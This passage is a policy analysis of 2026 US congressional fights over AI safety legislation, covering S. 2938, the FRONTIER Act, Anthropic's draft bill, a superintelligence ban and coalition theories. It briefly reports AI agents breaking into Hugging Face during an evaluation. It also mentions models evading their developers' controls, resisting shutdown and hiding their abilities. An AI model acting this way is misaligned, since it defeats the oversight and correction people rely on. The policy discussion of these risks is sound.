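Most of the other Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to Trump. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that "the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy our way of life" and that the United States had to stay competitive in AI. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was closer to Hawley, raising fraud and harm to children and asking how to make companies share information and report incidents. Roll Call did not report that any of the three backed S. 2938.

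Scott and Hawley both see the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy but disagree about what to do at home. Scott wants to keep building AI. Hawley had proposed in S. 321 to cut AI ties with China, and he thinks American AI companies need to be controlled whatever China does. Ernst's remark is a reasonable objection to a long pause in development but a weak one to S. 2938, which should delay releases very little.

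The Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments and had to make sure they were not "just empty declarations".

Those companies had made new commitments the day before, on 29 September, when AI executives met Trump and Johnson behind closed doors and signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence. NDTV Profit listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories. The accord makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and describes "layers of controls and audits" that it should adopt. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored its auditors would risk embarrassment, whereas under S. 2938 refusing the Energy Department's requests could bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. Republicans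 who opposed new rules could now cite the accord as evidence that the president was already dealing with the problem.

### Who tests, who can stop a model, and what happens to state laws

S. 2938 also competed with bills that would grant stronger powers. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had first introduced in 2023. In the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act that summer. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, wanted to ban superintelligence.

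Two weeks after Hawley rejected the idea of companies writing the regulations, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic said the bill reflected a framework it had published earlier in the year.

| Plan | Who would test | Who could stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
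| S. 2938 | The Energy Department, with independent assessors where feasible | Nobody, as long as the developer cooperates | Survive |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Commerce Department auditors in one version, but still in dispute | The government, with a challenge in federal court | Give way on certain AI risks |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Private assessors with a Commerce Department licence | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Many give way |
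| Sanders–Casar ban | No known testing scheme | Congress, through the ban itself and a pause | No known override |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators on a Commerce Department register | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Some give way, including California's |

The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks stalled partly over who would run the tests, according to Stan. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Cruz had reason to prefer the Commerce Department to the Energy Department, because Commerce already has AI safety researchers and his committee oversees it.

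Private assessors could start sooner than a government agency that has to hire its own experts, but they may have a conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's draft, laboratories could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings were far too generous. The Energy Department's testers would not depend on developers' fees.

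**Stopping a model.** The commerce secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act would extend to models in internal use, so it would cover evaluations like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The deployment ban in S. 2938 would not. A company that disobeyed an emergency order could face civil or criminal penalties. It is unclear whether the secretary could have used the power in July, because it requires a catastrophic risk, and few people would call a break-in at one software company a catastrophe, even a serious one.

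Anthropic's draft sets a more exact threshold. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

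That last restriction would protect Anthropic from a repeat of June, when the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Hawley's suspicion of rules written by companies therefore has some basis here, though the draft would also subject Anthropic to tests and outside evaluation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

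Cruz said his own aim was to prevent catastrophes involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those threats would not cover the hacking agents that had made a law seem urgent. The negotiators had also left open which precautions their proposed "duty of care" would require of developers. Reuters could not establish which precautions would count as reasonable, and the senators had published no text.

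The Sanders–Casar bill would bar superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government had an agency to protect the public. The summary that WLRN quoted defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Crowell & Moring listed other criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents arguably met the secured-systems criterion in July. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban could cover models that companies already use.

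A year earlier, Steve Bannon and thousands of others on the right and left had signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. Crowell & Moring named three members of Congress as backers of the bill: Sanders, Casar and the California Democrat Ro Khanna, all on the left. A populist who wants the ban might still object to creating a new federal agency or to giving Sanders a victory.

S. 2938 would not override state laws, which appeals to the governors and state lawmakers who fought the moratorium but gives Cruz and the technology companies nothing in return for accepting federal tests. The FRONTIER Act offered to override state laws in exchange for those tests, but by November Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. Her version would also add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and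 colleagues noted that she might go ahead without him.

On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. By 29 September, the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two sides had no agreement and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the elections. He said he was "frustrated by that."

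### The lame-duck session

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, but Republicans kept control until noon on 3 January 2027 (The Rio Times, *What a Lame-Duck Congress Can Still Pass*, 2026). Cruz had named the lame-duck session, the period between an election and the new Congress, as the next chance for his bill.

Congress had plenty of other work. Government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and the two chambers had not agreed on a defence bill. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) quoted Politico's list of other pending business, which did not include frontier models: the farm bill, nominations, permits for building projects, college sports and a ban on share trading by members of Congress.

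AI did get attention where it affected electricity bills or China. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The AI measures competing for a place in the defence bill were about chip exports. In early December S. 2938 still showed no sign of getting a committee or floor vote, and Cruz had begun talking about the next Congress. In an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, he said he hoped the two parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in that Congress.

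### The new majorities and the veto

By 1 December Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From January they will decide which bills get a committee vote and which reach the floor. S. 2938 will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again, with Blumenthal in the majority and Hawley in the minority. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, so he will no longer control hearings like the one in September.

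Cruz will no longer be able to keep a testing bill off the Commerce Committee's agenda. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee from 2021 to 2025, could return to the post. In October she published a framework, summarised in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would write standards for AI that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would check that a developer met the federal safeguards before it released a model. That check is stricter than anything in S. 2938, which does not require models to pass its tests.

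Cantwell also proposed a secure line to Beijing, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", for AI accidents that threatened either country. Hawley's S. 321 would ban much of the contact between American and Chinese AI researchers, but the two governments could still have an emergency line.

Democrats had not settled how to organise the work. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wanted a special Senate committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted a joint one with the House. Ron Wyden, the incoming chairman of the Finance Committee, asked for details first, and Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees made "no sense". On 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader over Van Hollen. Schumer's spokeswoman promised an "ambitious AI agenda" in January, but he had not said whether he wanted a new committee.

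If all 56 Democrats supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Hawley could be one of them. Democrats could also seek support from Cruz, who might bring more Republicans than Hawley but would probably want the bill to override state AI laws in exchange. Democrats who had spent 2025 defending those laws would have to decide whether federal testing was worth losing them.

Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Those Republicans would have to vote against a president who calls the danger a hoax, and Scott and Ernst showed little interest in opposing him even before he had a bill to veto.

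Democrats could attach a testing provision to the annual defence bill, which is harder for a president to reject. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him. Republicans voted for the override because they wanted the rest of the bill. A testing provision could therefore become law in the same way if negotiators from both parties first agreed to include it.

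Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale's forecast, *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), predicts that Democrats will use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test models before release and how well the government's testing centre is working. It also predicts questions about American companies that host Chinese open-weight models, a subject Hawley raised in S. 321. A committee can demand the results of tests that a laboratory has already run, which would give Congress some of the evidence S. 2938 was meant to produce. But Congress would have to pass a law to make the laboratory hand over a new model for the government to test.

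## Where the three motives agree and where they conflict

The table compares the main Senate attempts to restrict AI or preserve state restrictions. The motives are a judgement based on what sponsors and supporters said.

| Measure | Main motive | Sponsors | Main opponents | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 321, cutting AI ties with China | Hostility to China | 1 Republican | AI researchers, digital-rights advocates | No vote |
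| Amendment deleting the moratorium | Hostility to Big Tech, states' rights | 2 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Large technology companies, White House advisers | Adopted 99–1 |
| GAIN AI Act on chip sales | Hostility to China | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat | White House | Passed the Senate, then dropped from the defence bill |
| S. 2938, testing frontier models | All three | 1 Republican and 1 Democrat at introduction; Blackburn, a Republican, joined in March 2026 | Tech right, free-market groups | No vote |
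| GUARD Act on children's chatbots | Hostility to Big Tech | 7 Republicans, 13 Democrats | Software industry | Through committee 22–0, no known floor vote |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Fear of catastrophe | Kennedy, a Republican | Rand Paul | Blocked on the Senate floor |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Fear of catastrophe | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Trump, who hinted he would not sign new rules | Stalled without a published text |
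| Three chip measures in the 2026 defence bill | Hostility to China | Both parties | Some free-market conservatives | Cleared for the final bill, awaiting a vote |

Appealing to more motives did not win S. 2938 more sponsors. It addresses all three, but Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it alone and only Blackburn has joined them since. The GUARD Act, which is almost entirely about companies that harm children, has 20 sponsors. The comparison is a little unfair, because the GUARD Act went to a committee where Hawley sits and S. 2938 went to Cruz's. But senators can cosponsor a bill even if the chairman ignores it, and only one did. The GUARD Act also faced organised opposition from the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, which urged the committee to reject it over privacy and free speech, according to Newsmax.

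Measures against China got furthest when they were narrow and could go into a defence bill. The COINS Act's limits on investment became law that way in 2025, while no other senator has cosponsored Hawley's S. 321. Most senators who are hostile to China evidently want much milder measures than he does.

### Where the motives point the same way

People with any of the three motives distrust what AI companies promise about themselves. Critics of Big Tech remember what social media companies said about children. People who fear catastrophe think that a developer under commercial pressure will test its own model too leniently. Hausenloy described a separate grievance among China hawks, that Meta kept publishing its models despite reports that China's military was using them. Outside testing therefore appeals to all three groups, though they would disagree about what the testers should look for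 and what should happen to a company whose model does badly. S. 2938 avoids the second dispute by attaching no penalty to the result.

At least two of the motives are also reasons to tighten security for model weights. A hawk wants to stop China from copying models that American laboratories spent billions to train. Someone who fears catastrophe would worry about theft by anyone, because the thief could remove the model's safeguards and nobody could recall the copy. Hausenloy listed private weights, secrecy about training methods and criminal penalties for sharing restricted information among the tools of hawks who want to obstruct China. He also noted that Tom Cotton had proposed barring citizens of adversary countries from the national laboratories, which belong to the department that would run S. 2938's tests.

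Opponents of Big Tech have less reason to support keeping model weights secret. Secrecy leaves power with the companies that own the weights, and a university can examine them only if the developer shares them. Still, a security standard for the largest developers might be the easiest joint measure to write, and neither of Hawley's bills contains one. S. 321 would punish Americans who send AI technology to China, but it would not require laboratories to protect that technology from theft.

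The fight over the moratorium led the allies to a third agreement, that Congress should not cancel state laws without replacing them. But they would ask for different things in exchange for canceling those laws, and a governor who cares about the states' power to legislate may reject any deal.

### Winning the race or slowing down

Hausenloy quoted Cruz as saying that if there are going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". The argument behind the joke is that an American slowdown would not stop anyone else, and the lead would pass to a government that does not answer to American voters or courts and might be less careful.

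People who fear catastrophe reply that nobody wins by building a system that nobody can control. They also complain that companies invoke China to avoid rules that would hardly slow them down. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Robert Wright's newsletter NonZero that the easiest way for a company to escape regulation was to say "But China!" His complaint is a good answer to people who cite China against S. 2938, which should delay releases very little, but not to people who object to a long pause.

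How much the two sides really disagree depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. Testing that delayed each release by two weeks would barely reduce that lead, because they could keep training the next model in the meantime. A one-year pause in development would put them three months behind if China carried on at the same speed. If chip controls stretched the lead to 18 months, the United States would still be six months ahead after the same pause.

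People who want to slow AI development therefore have a good reason to support chip controls, and a China hawk could accept a pause that used up only part of a longer lead. But many hawks want the lead for its military value and would not give it up. The lead is also hard to measure. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the OpenAI model it roughly matched, which suggests a lead much shorter than nine months, at least for that kind of model in early 2025.

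Even some left-wing critics of AI have turned to export controls. In spring 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, proposed a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passed safeguards. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, noted in *AI populism's safety problem* that companies might respond by developing AI in countries with even fewer rules. The bill tries to prevent this with broad export controls, which Hashim called a stopgap at best. He criticised the bill for not addressing how to reach an international treaty, the question on which hawks and safety advocates disagree most.

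### Cutting ties or cooperating on safety

In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The agreement also set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Despite the name, the talks are about AI in general, which Trump and his officials call "superintelligence".

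Before leaving for Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings, keep human judgement in control, warn each other of serious incidents and share "best practices for testing advanced models", according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the two presidents agreed on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

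A hawk's best objection to such talks is that safety knowledge can also improve weapons. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a bank must learn how to get its best performance, and an army could use the same techniques. China could learn more from the talks than it shared. The promise about military decisions is also hard to check, because an inspector can count missiles but cannot easily tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Rediff's short account mentions no means of verification.

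The reply is that each country gains when the other avoids an accident. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have blamed the American government. A phone call could prevent a dangerous response without revealing how the agents worked. Sharing test methods carries more risk, but officials could choose what to share. For example, they could describe how to detect a model that hides its abilities while keeping their work on cyberattacks secret.

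Bessent's statements suggest that a government can talk to China about accidents while refusing to sell it chips. Hostility to China is therefore compatible with cooperation on safety, but the full decoupling in S. 321 is not. According to Hausenloy, even the most extreme China hawks might accept limits on American superintelligence if China accepted the same limits and let inspectors verify them, because they fear a Chinese superintelligence more than they want an American one. But the inspectors and scientists on both sides would have to exchange a great deal of information about AI research, which S. 321 would make illegal.

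### Breaking up companies or letting them coordinate

Populists want technology companies to be smaller and weaker. Some people who fear catastrophe want the leading laboratories to agree to slow down, which is easier for five companies than for 50. Hawley has ruled out the antitrust exemption that such an agreement might need.

Opponents of Big Tech fear that the laboratories would use the exemption to form a cartel. A supporter of coordination would answer that Congress may take years to pass a law, while a careless competitor can overtake a careful laboratory in months.

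Congress could narrow the dispute by allowing agreements only on testing and on the size of training runs. It could require that the terms be public, expire after a year or two, and have the Justice Department's approval. Companies still couldn't discuss prices, wages or customers. The department already tells companies, on request, whether it intends to challenge a joint project, though its answer doesn't protect them from private lawsuits. An opponent of Big Tech might still reject this compromise, arguing that a department friendly to the industry would approve anything.

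Breaking up companies would not always make the race worse. If a court separated Google's search business from its AI laboratory, the number of frontier AI competitors would stay the same, whereas splitting the laboratory itself would add one. Someone who worries about both monopoly and catastrophe could support the first remedy and oppose the second, but a politician campaigning against Big Tech may not want to explain the difference.

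### Government control and conservative distrust of it

On 16 September 2026 John Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent. He was worried about models that improve themselves until people can no longer control them, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said the bill's open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

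Paul had also opposed the moratorium. His two positions are consistent if he distrusts federal power to overrule states or give orders to software companies. His votes helped people who wanted to keep state AI laws, but some of them now want federal rules that he is likely to resist. S. 2938 would give the federal government more power than Kennedy's bill would, since officials could demand a company's code and weights and would have to draft plans for licensing.

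Supporters of government testing can answer that AI companies already have the kind of unaccountable power that conservatives fear in a government. Hausenloy expected populists to worry about both, because AI could concentrate power in the state as well as in technology firms. The programme in S. 2938 would end after seven years and could not veto a model's release. Sceptics would reply that Congress often renews temporary programmes, and that a Democratic energy secretary could one day have access to every frontier model. The second concern is fair, because the programme's powers could outlast the people who created them.

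The clause on studying nationalization divides the groups in another way, since two senators could vote for it while hoping for opposite results. Hausenloy wrote that the most aggressive hawks might want a government-directed "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They would see public ownership as a way to build it faster, while people who fear catastrophe might want public ownership to slow or stop development. Hausenloy warned that a government project could provoke China into a matching effort and put bureaucrats and military planners in charge of technical decisions.

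Hawley uses liability to address the distrust of regulators. In a Washington Post article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quoted, he based his bill on what he called a fundamental principle of American law: "You are responsible for the damage you cause." A judge and jury would decide whether a company had been reckless, so Congress would not need to create an agency. But many conservatives distrust trial lawyers as much as regulators, which may be why so few Republicans have supported his liability bills.

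### Whether both of Hawley's bills could be law

S. 321 and S. 2938 overlap when a Chinese company offers Americans a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table covers this case and several others, assuming both bills became law on the same day.

| Case | S. 2938 alone | S. 321 alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company offers a large model to Americans | Legal if the company cooperates with the Energy Department | Illegal to import after 180 days | Illegal to import after 180 days |
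| An American company adapts a large Chinese model that it imported before the ban | The company must cooperate if its changes are substantial | Apparently legal to keep and use | The company must cooperate but may not ask the Chinese developer for research information |
| An American developer publishes a large model's weights | Legal if the developer cooperates | Possibly an illegal export if someone in China downloads them | Cooperation does not remove the risk of prosecution |
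| The Energy Department sends a test report to a Chinese developer | Required | Probably forbidden to the Americans who send it | Contradictory |
| An American and a scientist at a Chinese university write a paper on AI safety | Not affected | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The bills fit together best for American models that their developers keep private. The Energy Department could test them, and S. 321 would stop their owners from selling them to China. A China hawk who also fears AI might like that combination.

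For Chinese models, S. 321 would make much of S. 2938 pointless. The Energy Department could test them between day 90, the deadline for starting its programme, and day 180, when the import ban begins. After that, a Chinese developer could not lawfully send its weights even to government testers, because the ban has no exception for them. The Commerce Department might claim the power to license imports for testing, because a clause on civil penalties mentions licences, but nothing in S. 321 expressly grants that power. Blocking these tests would be a strange result for a hawk, who should want American experts to examine Chinese models.

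The two bills would conflict immediately over test reports. S. 2938 requires the programme to send the reports to developers, while S. 321 forbids Americans to pass information about AI research to a Chinese company. That ban would cover most federal scientists, who are American citizens, and most national laboratories, which American universities and companies run. A court would probably look for a way to let officials do what Congress had ordered, but it would be simpler for Congress to exempt government testing from S. 321. Congress would also need to decide which findings a Chinese company may see, because a report that showed DeepSeek how to fix its model's weaknesses would help the company that Hawley wrote S. 321 to oppose.

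The bills would have very different effects on safety research. S. 2938 could give government testers access to weights, code and training data that outside researchers seldom see. It would probably produce useful knowledge about how models deceive or resist control, but much of it would be classified, so university scientists could not check or build on it.

S. 321 would end most joint research with China, and its import ban would stop American academics from downloading new Chinese models to study them. The bill could also affect public discussion. NonZero described a livestream on the existential threat of AI that Sanders held with Tegmark, another American advocate, and two experts, one from Tsinghua University and one from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. If the bill had been law and Tegmark had explained his research to the two experts, he might have broken its ban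 on transferring AI research to an entity of concern, which carries a fine of up to $1 million.

Read literally, S. 321 would also prevent American officials from sharing test methods with Beijing in the new dialogue, because it treats the Chinese government as an entity of concern and makes no exception for diplomacy. A court probably wouldn't let a prosecutor charge the president's negotiators. But they would need advice from scientists outside government, who would have less protection and good reason not to take part.

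Two amendments would remove most of the conflict. Congress could exempt government testing and approved safety exchanges from S. 321 and replace the bill's long definition of AI with a list of sensitive technologies. The amended bill would look more like the chip and investment measures that other senators already support.

### What commentators expect of the alliance

The best argument that the alliance will last is a forecast Hausenloy made in April 2025, before most of the alliance existed. He expected populists to become "more comfortable with government intervention" as AI grew more powerful, because AI would threaten more of their lives and livelihoods. Hawley's bills and Bannon's call for a ban on superintelligence fit the forecast. But the rules he expected them to want were human oversight, taxes on computing and protection for unions. An alliance for regulating AI could therefore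 last for years without prioritizing the testing of frontier models.

Hashim is more doubtful. Writing mainly about the left, he called safety advocates "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI and said that the foundations of a wider coalition looked "shaky". When Sanders presented his bill on data centres, he spoke at length about extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim expected her to lead left-wing populism after Sanders and wondered whether its concern about extinction would last under her.

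The same could happen on the right. Hawley gave frontier testing a single sentence in his 2025 speech to national conservatives, and a successor might leave it out. Even so, Hashim did not advise safety advocates to leave the alliance. He thought populism might be their only way to be heard, because expert proposals with strong powers had little chance, which makes the alliance tactical for them.

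A tactical alliance might still be enough to pass a law if a crisis came while it lasted. Solender observed that Congress now cooperates across parties mostly in a crisis, and pointed to the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But the sponsors of those laws had agreed on a text, while senators had several competing proposals after the Hugging Face attack and had not agreed on one.

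Robert Wright thinks AI needs international rules. For example, he argued that if only the United States taxed data centres, companies would build more of them abroad, so the tax would slow AI only a little. Countries would need to agree on a minimum tax, as 136 of them once did for corporate taxes. Republicans, many of them Trump supporters, led US opposition to that agreement. Wright hoped that people on the right who fear AI might support international rules, but he called this "a pretty wild dream" because they dislike global governance and cooperation with China. He mentioned that Bannon sometimes plays a song called "Take Down the CCP" on his podcast.

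Wright's argument implies that working with populists could make an agreement less likely, although he did not say so. If safety advocates need Hawley's support at home, they may hesitate to criticise a bill such as S. 321 that would stop them from working with Chinese colleagues. Tegmark's experience is some evidence against this worry. He appeared with the Chinese experts and on Bannon's podcast on the same day, and neither Sanders nor Bannon seems to have made him choose. A vote on a treaty would be a harder test, because Bannon could no longer ignore the disagreement.

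Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued that safety advocates should instead make a deal with the tech right, in which the federal government would override state laws and adopt rules for frontier safety. He thought the tech right was politically weak because it brings expertise and money but few voters, and that its influence would decline as the public came to care more about AI. But he expected populists who understand the technology poorly to replace it. He feared they would sell less AI to friendly countries, slow its use at home in ways that eventually hurt workers, and push the development that matters most for safety further into secrecy.

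He also had a tactical reason for wanting the tech right to keep its influence in the White House. That influence keeps Republicans divided on AI, so outsiders can use one faction to block the other. If populists took over the White House too, they and the Republicans in Congress could act together, and safety advocates would lose that leverage. He dismissed proposals such as S. 2938 as "congressional self-promotion", and said that introducing unlikely bills was "a categorically different beast than actual lawmaking".

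Later events support part of Leicht's argument. The deal he wanted resembles the FRONTIER Act and the bill Cruz was negotiating, both of which would give the government stronger powers over dangerous models than S. 2938 would. Leicht also doubted that removing the tech right would end chip sales to China, because Nvidia had direct influence with Trump. In November 2026 Trump lobbied for Jensen Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive, which suggests Leicht was right.

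But his plan needs a partner who can deliver a deal. Cruz's talks had stalled, and Trump had said that existing powers were enough. A safety advocate who dropped Hawley for that deal could have ended 2026 with neither. Leicht also admitted that his advice depends on his view that slowing AI down in general does not make it safer. People who think a slowdown would make AI safer have a much stronger reason to prefer populists, even badly informed ones.

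### Bootleggers, Baptists and core beliefs

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article in the magazine Regulation, the economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation for odd political alliances. Some American towns made bars and liquor shops close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought it wrong to sell alcohol on the Sabbath, which gave politicians a respectable public reason for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because the closures brought them customers. The two groups did not need to meet or agree with each other.

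Yandle's theory predicts that a rule will do best when some supporters have moral reasons for it and others profit from it, and that its details will suit those who profit. Tennessee's ELVIS Act fits well, because musicians have a moral claim to their own voices and also earn money from them. Hawley's proposal to let only people drive trucks would have both kinds of supporter, since drivers would keep their wages and religious conservatives would see it as a defence of human dignity. The GAIN AI Act would have helped American companies that were short of chips, and hawks argued for it on patriotic grounds.

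The tech right accuses Anthropic of being a bootlegger, in Yandle's sense, that wants rules its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Its election spending and draft bill fit the accusation, but a company that sincerely feared catastrophe could do the same. Yandle's theory can't settle the matter because it concerns who gains from a rule, not whether the rule is justified.

S. 2938 has many supporters with moral motives ("Baptists") but no obvious supporter who would profit from it (a "bootlegger"). A large company might welcome the bill's minimum fine, which would be trivial for a giant but ruinous for a small developer, yet no large developer has publicly championed the bill. The bill has struggled so far, as the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory would predict.

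The moratorium fits Yandle's account less well, because it had both parts of his alliance and still lost 99 to 1. Microsoft and Meta stood to profit from it, and supporters who warned about China provided a public-spirited argument. But its opponents also had a moral cause, and protecting children and musicians was apparently easier to defend than a general promise to beat China.

In a 1988 article in the journal Policy Sciences, the political scientist Paul Sabatier argued that people form lasting coalitions around core beliefs, such as how far the government should control markets or whose welfare matters most. Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as which agency should run a programme or how large a fine should be. Coalition members will give up secondary beliefs to protect core ones. His theory predicts that people who share core beliefs will settle their practical disputes, while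 people who agree only on a particular measure will stop cooperating when the measure or the circumstances change.

Hawley and Blumenthal fit the first prediction. Between 2023 and 2025, they replaced licensing with testing and dropped the right to sue from their joint bill on frontier models, but they kept the idea that someone outside the companies must examine the most powerful systems. Paul's record also fits, if distrust of federal power is one of his core beliefs. He opposed both the moratorium and Kennedy's kill switch, although they had different supporters and would have moved AI policy in opposite directions.

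The campaign against the moratorium partly fits the second prediction. Its members had little in common beyond the provision they wanted to remove, and Blackburn was soon drafting a bargain over preemption that some of the others would reject. But many of the same people reunited in November 2025 to keep the moratorium out of the defence bill. A group without a shared core can evidently re-form when the same threat returns, which Sabatier's distinction alone would not predict.

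The two theories suggest different approaches to the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar. A sponsor following Yandle would seek help from companies that would gain from a federal law, while one following Sabatier would first find out which disputes concern core beliefs. The choice between the Commerce and Energy Departments looks secondary, so the negotiators should be able to settle it. Preemption may be closer to a core belief for Cruz, who has pursued it since the moratorium, and for Democrats who see state laws as the only protection people have.

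Sabatier's distinction is easy to misuse, because an observer can call any belief "core" after someone has refused to give it up. He also thought that researchers should follow a policy for a decade or more before judging how it changes, and Hawley published his first principles for AI legislation only in June 2023.
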